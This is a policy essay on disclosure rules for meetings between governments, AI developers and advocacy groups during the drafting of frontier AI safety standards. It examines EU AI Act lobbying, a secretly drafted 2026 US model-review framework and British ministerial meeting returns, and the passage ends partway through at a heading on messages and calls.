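# Disclosing meetings between government, AI developers and advocacy groups when frontier AI safety standards are drafted

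## How AI safety standards are drafted and what disclosure covers

A frontier AI safety standard is any text that sets out how the most capable AI models should be tested, secured or released. Some standards are laws with penalties, and others are voluntary. While officials write a standard, they talk to developers and advocacy groups. Developers are the companies that build the models. Advocacy groups are the non-profits, campaigns, think tanks and unions that want to influence the standard but don't build models. A contact is any exchange between officials and developers or advocacy groups about the standard's content, whether by meeting, call, message or document. A disclosure rule determines whether and how soon the public learns that a contact took place and what the two sides said or shared.

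### Who holds the pen

The first version of a law is often written by a body other than the legislature that passes it. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settled on changes, and the three institutions then negotiated the final wording in closed talks known as trilogues.

In the United States, federal agencies turn broad statutes into specific binding rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Voluntary frameworks are not subject to that procedure, though the National Institute of Standards and Technology still took comments on its AI Risk Management Framework. By contrast,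 the White House is withholding the details of its 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models before release, which major AI companies helped to draft, according to 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies ahead of first big regulation push*.

The European Union also uses codes of practice and harmonised standards. A code of practice is a voluntary text that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) puts the AI Office and the standards bodies in one category because both turn legal provisions into specifications that companies can act on.

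*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts over 1,000 experts contributing to the harmonised standards for AI under a joint committee called JTC 21. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the committee's members come largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups may join but many lack the money or do not know that they can. Because officials do not draft the standards in that committee, a rule requiring only officials to publish their meetings would miss most of what goes into a harmonised standard.

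### When outsiders can change the text

Outsiders can influence a standard at roughly four points: the choice of agenda, the first draft, private comments on the draft, and the last edits. Disclosure can affect the standard only during the drafting window, the period from the start of drafting to the final text.

Observers disagree about how much the earliest stage of drafting matters. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) quotes a policy executive at a European think tank who called the time before any proposal exists potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like. By contrast, a 2014 draft recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, held that private contacts before an agency publishes its proposed rule do little or no harm and help it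 gather information. Both views can be right, because ACUS was writing about a procedure in which everyone later sees the proposal and can challenge it. Where the public sees a text only when it is finished, or never, it has no later chance to correct an unbalanced draft.

Private comments and late edits are better documented for the AI Act than for most texts, thanks to Corporate Europe Observatory's 2023 investigation, *Byte by byte*. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it worked from meeting registers and documents obtained through freedom of information requests. During the trilogues, Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states, and Microsoft wanted references to independent experts deleted. Meta sent a 134-page document that an advocacy group with a handful of staff could hardly match. It was laid out like the negotiators' own working paper, with three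 columns for the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Meta put its own wording for dozens of articles, with justifications, in a fourth column, where the negotiators would have put their draft agreement.

### Why officials need developers, and the risk of capture

Officials cannot simply exclude developers from drafting, because developers hold most of the technical knowledge about how their models behave, and much of it is unpublished. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas but still urged policymakers to draw on industry expertise, with independent checks on companies' safety claims. The same applies to lobbying in general. The background text to the OECD's *Recommendation on Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying*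 (2010), the first international guidelines on the subject, credits lobbyists with bringing policymakers "much needed insights and data" but warns that the financially powerful may monopolise influence.

When that happens, the result may be regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, in which established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Later writers added the reverse case, in which firms get rules that are too weak, or no rules at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI meets all of them. Other parties besides developers also have something to gain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*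 (2025) names schools, healthcare, law, finance and the media as entrenched interests that could try to sway an AI regulator.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers brought about. A contact record, the written account of who met whom and what they said, is evidence about industry influence only. It doesn't show whether the outcome goes against the public interest, and people disagree about what that interest is. The study's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

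In its final recommendation of 2014, ACUS rejected a general ban on private contacts in US rulemaking, reasoning that a ban would undermine a flexible and non-adversarial procedure. It preferred to keep the benefits of such contacts while reducing the harm. Disclosure is the main way to do this.

### The channels of influence

The study by Wei and colleagues was an early attempt to map how AI companies influence US policy. In January and February 2024, the first author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at European and British think tanks or similar bodies. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered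 most in AI policy at the time. The table below lists the six that came up most often. Its last column is inferred from how each channel works and does not come from the study.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) | What a contact record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 | Part of it, if records start before the first draft |
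| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings | 13 | Most of it |
| Academic capture | Fund labs, research centres and professorships | 10 | Nothing |
| Information management | Hold back facts, or release the flattering ones | 9 | What a company handed over, never what it kept |
| Status | Profit from officials' regard for technical and social standing | 7 | At most, who got a meeting |
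| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and co-host press events | 7 | Nothing |

The counts show how many interviews singled out a channel, not how much that channel changes policy. The sample was small and not random, and the prompt table may have shaped the answers. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Where they feared capture, the majority feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. Most also doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, while another cited two US disclosure statutes, one for lobbyists and one for foreign agents, as strictly enforced and effective. The table suggests that the doubts are reasonable, because a contact record covers one of the six channels well and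 another only in part.

Later studies have widened the list. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They list private meetings separately from lobbying, as communications outside the regulated channels. This distinction matters for deciding which contacts a rule should cover. They do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their labels required considerable judgement. The two readers of each article agreed fully on only 21 of the 100 before discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 from Reuters. This gap suggests that ordinary news coverage is a poor substitute for an official record. It cannot be used to estimate how common lobbying is, because the researchers had gathered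 the first set with capture in mind.

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. The researchers conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by supplying more information than anyone else. Citation counts miss some information, such as a developer's description of its own unpublished tests. Even so, if companies do gain influence over officials by supplying information, they probably do so mainly through other channels, and private contacts are an obvious candidate.

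OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Spending totals show the scale of lobbying but not what anyone asked for.

### Three purposes, three kinds of record

People call for disclosure for different reasons. Some want equal access. If officials meet developers every week and advocacy groups twice a year, they want that imbalance to be visible so that someone can correct it. In its *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council*, a response to the 2024 update of the lobbying guidelines, Transparency International asks governments to apply the guidelines in ways that "make influence more equal".

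Others want accountability for the decision, so the public can see who asked for a change, who granted it and why. Suspicion of corporate influence on government is widespread. In a 2023 OECD survey, 43% of respondents in member countries thought it likely that their government would accept a corporation's demand for a policy that helped its industry but harmed society.

A third aim, and the one lawyers tend to stress, is a better factual record. ACUS noted that when an official relies on a claim made in private, other parties lose the chance to test it and reply, and a court reviewing the decision may lack information it needs.

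The AI Act shows how much the required records differ in what they reveal. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI among those that senior Commission officials registered in 2023: 84 with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. The list of names and dates revealed this imbalance, but not what the companies had argued. The group used a freedom of information request to get the minutes of a March 2023 meeting, in which Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology itself. Independent researchers need records like these minutes to read and dispute companies' arguments.

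Neither document is enough for accountability. The Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk in the months after lobbying peaked, and Corporate Europe Observatory reads this as a success for the companies. That may be right, but the timing does not prove it, because members could have changed their minds for other reasons. Proving influence would require a record that links a request to an edit and gives the official's reason for making it. Official acknowledgement of a comment does not prove influence either. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

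### Contacts and models

In AI policy, "transparency" usually means what developers publish about their models. Bommasani and colleagues use it this way, calling for more information on where training data comes from, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects afterwards. They also want protection for whistleblowers and access for outside evaluators. None of their eight principles concerns meetings between companies and officials.

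Developers are responsible for disclosing facts about their models, while the government is primarily responsible for disclosing how it wrote the standard. A government could therefore require companies to publish every test result but keep secret how it chose the tests. The two kinds of disclosure overlap when a developer gives officials unpublished results to support a point about the draft. The record of that contact then contains facts about the model that the developer may have good reasons to want kept private.

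### The five choices

Whoever writes a disclosure rule has to settle five matters, and a narrow answer to one can undo generous answers to the rest.

1. Processes: which drafting exercises the rule covers. If it covers only laws and binding rules, a government can escape it by issuing a voluntary framework or leaving the details to a standards committee.

2. People and channels: whose contacts count, and by what means. A register of ministers' formal meetings leaves out the staff who write the text, and also the dinners that interviewees described to Wei and colleagues.

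3. Content: how much a record contains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is a review of evidence and no standard, names 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations as reviewers. From that list a reader learns who took part and nothing about what any of them wanted changed. (It also puts NASSCOM, the trade body of India's technology industry, under civil society.) The California report names the reviewers of its draft and adds a chapter on the feedback and the resulting changes.

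4. Timing: how long after a contact its record appears, a delay known as the publication lag. If the record comes out while the drafting window is open, a rival or a critic can still answer. After that it can serve accountability, but it comes too late to improve the text.

5. Exceptions: what officials may hold back, on grounds such as security, trade secrets or the need for frank talk. The wording matters a great deal here, because an exception for "information about model capabilities" would cover almost any serious conversation with a developer.

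## Which drafting processes to cover: the unpublished US framework

Between May and August 2026, the US government wrote a frontier AI safety standard without publishing a draft, inviting public comment or releasing the final text. The standard is a voluntary framework under which developers can let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other outside partners get access. Any disclosure rule must first define which drafting processes it covers, and this framework is a hard case because US law attaches few disclosure duties to such texts. The executive order behind the framework is public, as are the president's remarks and several letters from senators and campaigners. Most other information about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

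### From a mandatory draft to a voluntary order

The contacts began in April. On April 28, White House cybersecurity officials met representatives of technology companies to discuss the newest models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, then emailed questions to industry. The email had no list of recipients, and recipients seem to have received different questions. Officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an executive order, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which drew on the New York Times. At that point the order would have set up a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight process.

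The first draft's contents are less certain. In October two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, gave their account in a letter to the administration. The fullest press report on the letter is Li Dan's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The senators wrote that the cyber director's office had drafted a mandatory scheme in May, with a 60-day government assessment followed by 75 days of testing with a restricted set of users. The government, they wrote, could have blocked a model that posed unacceptable risks. Citing press reports, they said officials made the scheme voluntary and narrowed it after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected.

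That order of events may be right, but as with the AI Act, timing alone doesn't prove influence. Axios reported on 5 May that some officials already favoured a system that would give the government first access to new models without the power to block them. The companies may have persuaded the administration or strengthened a faction that was winning anyway. Dated contact records, with the drafts attached, would help show which happened.

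By the third week of May the scheme was voluntary. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, says the cyber director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on 19 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft from those days, which allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with the heads of five AI companies invited, but the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand.

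Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Unnamed officials attributed his change of mind to a phone call that morning from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Warren and Blumenthal cite reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also took their concerns to Trump.

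Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Politico had published the leaked draft on 22 May, so outsiders could compare the two. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found them nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) identified two notable differences. The signed version cut the review window from 90 days to 30 and added the secretary of commerce to the officials to be consulted. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window. A managing director at BGR called the result "a minor win for the tech industry".

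The smaller change, from 90 to 30, is the best documented. A leak lets anyone confirm it, but not the reason for it. The evidence for the much larger change, from mandatory to voluntary review, comes from press reports, and the senators were still asking for the successive drafts in October.

### What Executive Order 14409 makes secret

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) is published in the Federal Register. Section 3 assigned two tasks, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency).

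Section 3(a) required the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) required the agencies to design the framework "with AI developers". The framework had to let a developer ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access under confidentiality and security terms, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. Section 3(b) neither classifies the framework nor orders its publication. Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for a licensing requirement.

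The government can keep a test secret and still publish the terms on which it gets access to a model, protects a company's property and picks partners. The order treats the test and the terms separately, but officials have withheld both. Section 3(b) also names developers as the only outside participants in designing the standard, so the president in effect told the agencies to write it with the companies it would apply to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier testing agreements between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, made no provision for public transparency either.

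### Edits in July, a briefing in August

In late July Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent back edits, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026). The law blog Data Privacy + Security Insider adds that the cyber director's office reportedly circulated the draft and that the companies submitted their edits jointly. A joint submission would have legal consequences, but there is less evidence for it than for the edits themselves. No one has published the edits.

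On 11 May Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington non-profit that works on AI policy, wrote to the White House asking it to review models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks as well, and it published the letter. Three weeks later Trump signed an order whose benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. Anyone can therefore see that the group did not get what it asked for on this point, but outsiders cannot run the same check on the three developers.

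An unnamed White House official said on Monday 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Staff-level meetings with industry followed on 4 August. The names of the attendees come from people familiar with the matter. Fortune (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, added Google, and one of her sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

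The public also learned of the decision not to publish from unnamed sources. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials told the companies directly about the decision and about a public event later that month to promote the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers models that are closed-source, are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. It doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, covered models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access.

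### The case for secrecy and the objections

The administration has said little to justify not publishing the framework. The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said that unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House declined to comment to Axios on the decision, did not answer Semafor's question about the reasons for it, and did not respond to repeated requests from CBS News in September.

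There are reasons to keep the benchmark secret and to consult quickly and narrowly, but they don't explain why the framework's ordinary terms should stay private once the drafting is over. An adversary might learn from a published threshold which cyber capabilities worry the NSA. Sixty days is short for a public consultation, and only a few developers have models advanced enough to be covered, so officials had reason to start with them.

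Smaller developers objected on two grounds. Some in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Nolan found that makers of open models were unsure whether they could submit them, and worried that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the big companies. This is plausible, since only they know the terms and can plan around them. The reported exclusion of open models partly offsets this advantage, because it spares their makers a review that their larger rivals face.

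Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might withhold parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". They also asked for transparent development but did not say what that would involve. Publishing the text alone would not have shown readers which sentences came from a developer. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House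 AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the text that month under freedom of information law.

Five Democratic senators had already asked about records in their U.S. Senate letter (2026) of 3 August, which concerned both the framework and an earlier episode. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. Over the next 18 days, the senators wrote, the two sides negotiated "outside of public view" until the department lifted the restriction. In their seventh question, the senators asked how the administration records the changes to a model that it formally or informally asks a developer to make, so that it complies with public records laws. A rule written only to catch lobbying would miss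 such contacts, because the government is putting pressure on the company.

Warren and Blumenthal went further in their letter of 5 October to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, describes it as seeking answers on industry influence. By Li's account, they asked for:

- records of in-person meetings and other communications between companies and officials about the order
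- the different versions of the draft
- a 31-item questionnaire that the cyber director's office had reportedly sent to industry, with the companies' replies
- whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups, operators of critical infrastructure or academics
- what the tests measure, and what happens when a model fails

The first four items are close to a full set of contact records. The senators requested them more than five months after the first known meeting and two months after the drafting window had closed, and wanted answers by 19 October. It is unclear whether any department replied, and the senators could not compel a reply because they were in the minority party. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that this changes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the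 power to subpoena.

### The accord of 29 September

By then the White House had a second text, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump posted on his social network after meeting more than a dozen technology leaders on 29 September. He had signed it with Musk, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology and should set up four layers of control: internal monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that safeguards work, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that receives reports of problems. Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding."

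The accord's text is public, but it is unclear how it was drafted. No advocacy group signed it, and the companies' announcement included neither a draft nor a list of meetings. Warren and Blumenthal cite reports that Zuckerberg was central to shaping the accord and that Huang helped bring in other companies. If that is right, the companies settled much of it among themselves, and even a complete log of officials' meetings would show only the end of the process. Because the accord was published, critics could attack its terms the day it appeared, which they could not do with the unpublished framework. Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster".

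### Why the ordinary duties did not apply

American law has two general ways to open this kind of work to the public. One is the public comment procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for binding rules. Agencies have added ways of recording private contacts to that procedure. The act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which might cover some of the NSA's role. It also exempts general statements of policy. A voluntary framework looks like such a statement, and section 3(c) of the order makes that reading easier. The order itself was not subject to the procedure, because the president is not an "agency" under the act, as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992).

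Courts sometimes consider how an agency uses a document rather than what the agency calls it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside a guidance document because the agency was treating it as binding in practice. A challenger might argue that "voluntary" review is compulsory when the same government can shut down a company's models with an export order. To win, the challenger would have to start without a copy of the framework and show how officials use it.

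The other device is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Congress passed to open up outside groups that advise the executive branch. It applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a committee, panel, task force or similar group with at least one member who is not a federal official.
2. The president or an agency established the group or "utilizes" it.
3. The purpose is to obtain advice or recommendations.

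A group that meets the test needs a charter and members whose points of view are "fairly balanced". It must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, keep detailed minutes and make its papers available. Officials can close a session to protect classified material or trade secrets, but the public still learns that the committee exists and who sits on it. For drafting AI safety standards, the balance requirement may be the most valuable part, since it could put an advocacy group on the committee.

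The Act has large gaps, which courts and officials have widened. Under government regulations, it does not cover a meeting at which each participant gives individual advice, even if a dozen companies attend. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) the Supreme Court read the Act's word "utilize" narrowly, and later decisions confine it to groups that officials manage or control. A body that companies organise for themselves therefore tends to fall outside the Act. In *In re Cheney* (2005), about the vice president's energy task force, the appeals court held that outsiders do not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee unless they have a vote or a veto. Outsiders can therefore attend, argue and supply text without bringing the group under the Act. The Act also gives members of the public no express right to sue.

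The working group of executives and officials that was reported in early May could have met the test if the executives had been given a vote. The signed order created no such group and only told agencies to work "with AI developers". There is no evidence that officials dropped the group to avoid the Act, but dropping it had that effect. On 4 August officials presented a finished text, which is not obviously a request for advice.

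The July edits are the hardest case to decide. Three companies returned one marked-up draft, which looks much like advice from a group. The Act probably does not apply if the companies decided on their own to coordinate, but the argument that it does is much stronger if officials asked them for a joint response. The public has not seen the emails that would show which happened, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether there was a duty to disclose.

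### Form, issuing body or effect

A new disclosure rule could define its scope by a text's legal form, the body that issues it, or its practical effect. The table applies a simple version of each test to the American episodes of 2026.

| Text | Legal form: binding rules only | Issuing body: departments and agencies | Practical effect: texts developers are expected to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not covered | Not covered, since the president issued it | Covered, since it fixed the 30-day window |
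| The voluntary framework | Not covered | Covered in part: the departments in charge, but not the White House staff who ran the contacts | Covered |
| The accord of 29 September | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if officials expect the companies to keep to it |
| Terms for restoring Anthropic's models in June | Not covered, since they concerned a single company | Covered, through the Commerce Department | Covered for that company, if the terms set safety conditions |

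If disclosure depends on a text's legal form, an official knows on the first day whether the text will be a binding rule, and so whether to keep records. But this test covers none of the processes in the table. Adding "voluntary frameworks" to the list of forms would help, but the test would still miss any form not listed, such as an accord.

A list of issuing bodies is nearly as clear and does not depend on labels, but officials can move the work to an office that is not on it. The order put three departments in charge of the framework and gave the national cyber director a consulting role, but according to press accounts the director's office sent out the questions, briefed the companies and circulated the draft. More recently, staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A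 list would therefore have to include the White House. That would invite a constitutional dispute over how far Congress may subject the president's advisers to disclosure, a concern that also influenced the Supreme Court's narrow reading in 1989. A president who wanted disclosure could order it for the White House without that difficulty.

A test based on a text's practical effect comes closest to what matters. OpenAI's chief executive said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so the framework was already affecting how at least one developer prepared a release. But records have to be made while a text is still a draft, when nobody can be sure what effect it will have. If officials made that judgment themselves, they would have an incentive to predict that their text won't matter much.

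The remedy is to tie the duty to disclose to an event officials can observe. The duty could begin when an official first shows an outsider a draft, or asks an outsider what a text on testing, securing or releasing frontier models should contain. That trigger would have covered the framework by late July at the latest, and probably from the first briefings and questions in the spring. It would have covered the accord from the first exchange of wording with the White House. A list of bodies is still useful as a backstop, with every text on frontier models from a listed body presumed to be covered. Engineers at a testing agency talk to developers constantly about particular models, so those conversations should count only when they turn to what the standard itself will require.

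## Whose meetings and messages to publish: the British rules

A disclosure rule has to specify whose contacts and which channels of communication it covers, as well as which drafting exercises. Britain has published ministers' meetings with outside organisations since 2010. Its rules are based mainly on seniority, so ministers and the most senior civil servants publish their meetings, but political advisers and the officials who write most government texts do not.

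### What one entry contains

The Ministerial Code requires departments to publish details of ministers' meetings every quarter. The current instructions are in the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025). Each entry gives the minister's name, the date, the outside organisation and the purpose of the meeting. Departments should name the topic and the policy affected, and avoid phrases such as "introductory meeting". They leave out the names of the organisation's representatives unless they are senior media figures. For a large roundtable, departments may give a collective description instead of a list.

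An entry about a frontier AI standard might therefore give only a minister, a date, the name OpenAI and the words "testing of advanced models". Readers would learn that the company had access, but not whether it wanted tougher tests or none, and they would not see any papers it handed over.

Departments decide case by case what counts as a meeting. Conversations in person and by video count, but a phone call counts only if it replaces an official meeting or takes the form of one. A conversation at a reception or conference counts if the minister came away with views on government business. Departments don't normally list meetings at party conferences. They also leave out meetings about services a company already provides to them under contract, but they should list wider talks with the same company.

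Departments also omit meetings that fall under certain exemptions in freedom of information law. One exemption protects policy that is still being developed, which includes a draft safety standard. A department could therefore use this exemption to omit the meetings that matter most, although it is supposed to consider first whether it could publish a carefully worded entry instead.

The civil servants who must publish their meetings appear in the Cabinet Office's *Senior Officials' business expenses, hospitality received and meetings with external organisations* (2024). They are the permanent secretaries who run departments, the directors general one rank below them, and some of the directors at the next rank down: finance directors, commercial directors, and directors in charge of a project in the government's major projects portfolio. A director who makes AI policy is not on that list.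 (One sentence near the start of the guidance extends the duty to every official of director rank or above, which contradicts the detailed annex.)

### How late the returns are

Returns for January to March are due by the end of June, and the other quarters follow the same pattern. A department that publishes on the deadline therefore discloses each meeting three to six months after it took place.

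Departments have become more punctual. Transparency International UK, the British chapter of the anti-corruption group, found that the returns for all four quarters of 2025 met the government's own deadlines. The timetable is now a bigger problem than missed deadlines. The American framework had a 60-day drafting window, from 2 June to about 1 August. On the British timetable, the public would have learned of a June meeting by the end of September and of a July meeting by the end of December. The edits that three companies reportedly sent back in July would never have appeared, because sending a marked-up document does not count as a meeting.

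The returns are also hard to use because each department publishes its own spreadsheets on its own pages. The last Conservative government was developing a single database, but by December 2024 the Labour government that followed had made no public commitment to finish it, according to Spotlight on Corruption (2024), a campaign group. Spotlight on Corruption, Transparency International UK and Unlock Democracy later studied the returns for the government's ethics watchdog. They found some improvement under Labour but "enormous room for improvement", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Report on government transparency releases suggests “enormous room for improvement”*.

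### The register of consultant lobbyists

Britain also has a statutory register of lobbyists, created by the Lobbying Act 2014. It covers consultants who lobby ministers or permanent secretaries for paying clients. It does not cover in-house lobbyists, such as people who lobby for the AI developer, charity, union or think tank that employs them. Ireland and Canada, by contrast, require in-house lobbyists to report too.

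The Act's scope is narrow because Parliament designed it to work together with the quarterly returns, according to a 2024 report by a committee of MPs, summarised by WiredGov. If Google meets a minister, the return names Google, but if a consultancy meets the minister for Google, the return may name only the consultancy, and the public needs the register to find the client. This works as long as the returns are complete. When an in-house lobbyist contacts someone who publishes no meetings, the contact appears in neither the returns nor the register.

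The register contains very little information, even about consultants. McCarpra explains in *Mandelson scandal proves it's time to rewrite lobbying rules* that Global Counsel, the lobbying firm that the former minister Peter Mandelson co-founded, only had to list the software company Palantir as a client. It did not have to say whom it had lobbied for Palantir, when, or about what. The register had 283 entries when McCarpra wrote in February 2026.

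Estimates of the lobbying register's coverage are percentages of different totals. Wingate, in *'Wholly inadequate' lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*, reports that consultants make up about 20% of British lobbyists. Consultants below the £90,000 threshold for value-added tax need not register. The ethics watchdog was told that the register covers 4–6% of lobbying, and Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations named in departments' returns were on the register. By any of these measures, a reader interested in AI developers will learn far more from the returns.

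### Special advisers

Special advisers are political appointees who work directly for ministers. They declare gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures under the Cabinet Office's *Special advisers' gifts and hospitality received, and meetings with Senior Media Figures* (2024). They do not have to declare meetings with technology companies.

Varun Chandra was chief business adviser to Keir Starmer, then the prime minister. Between October 2024 and October 2025, Chandra held 16 meetings with senior people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta, Eastern Eye reported, citing documents obtained by the Guardian. None of the meetings was disclosed at the time. At least four dealt with changes to regulation, and Joel Kaplan, a Meta vice-president, gave Chandra feedback on Britain's "regulatory landscape". Executives from Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised AI, data centres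 and the zones where the government plans to speed up data-centre construction. Chandra also offered to help Oracle's top British executive meet the prime minister.

It took 12 months of freedom of information requests to confirm the meetings. When the Guardian asked for all of Chandra's outside meetings, the Cabinet Office called the request "vexatious" and too burdensome to answer. Yet civil servants already record special advisers' meetings, so publishing them regularly would not require a new note-taking system. Downing Street defended the meetings as a core part of the job. That is a fair response to claims that they were improper, but it also suggests that such contacts are routine, which strengthens the case for listing them.

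The reported notes show that a company can take its views on regulation to someone close to the prime minister without the contact appearing in any return, although they do not show anyone lobbying on a frontier safety standard.

Outside appointments can also make it unclear whether a meeting should be published. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest. Departments normally leave meetings with public bodies out of their returns, so whether a meeting with Clifford appeared would depend on whether he was representing Anthropic or ARIA.

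### Messages and calls

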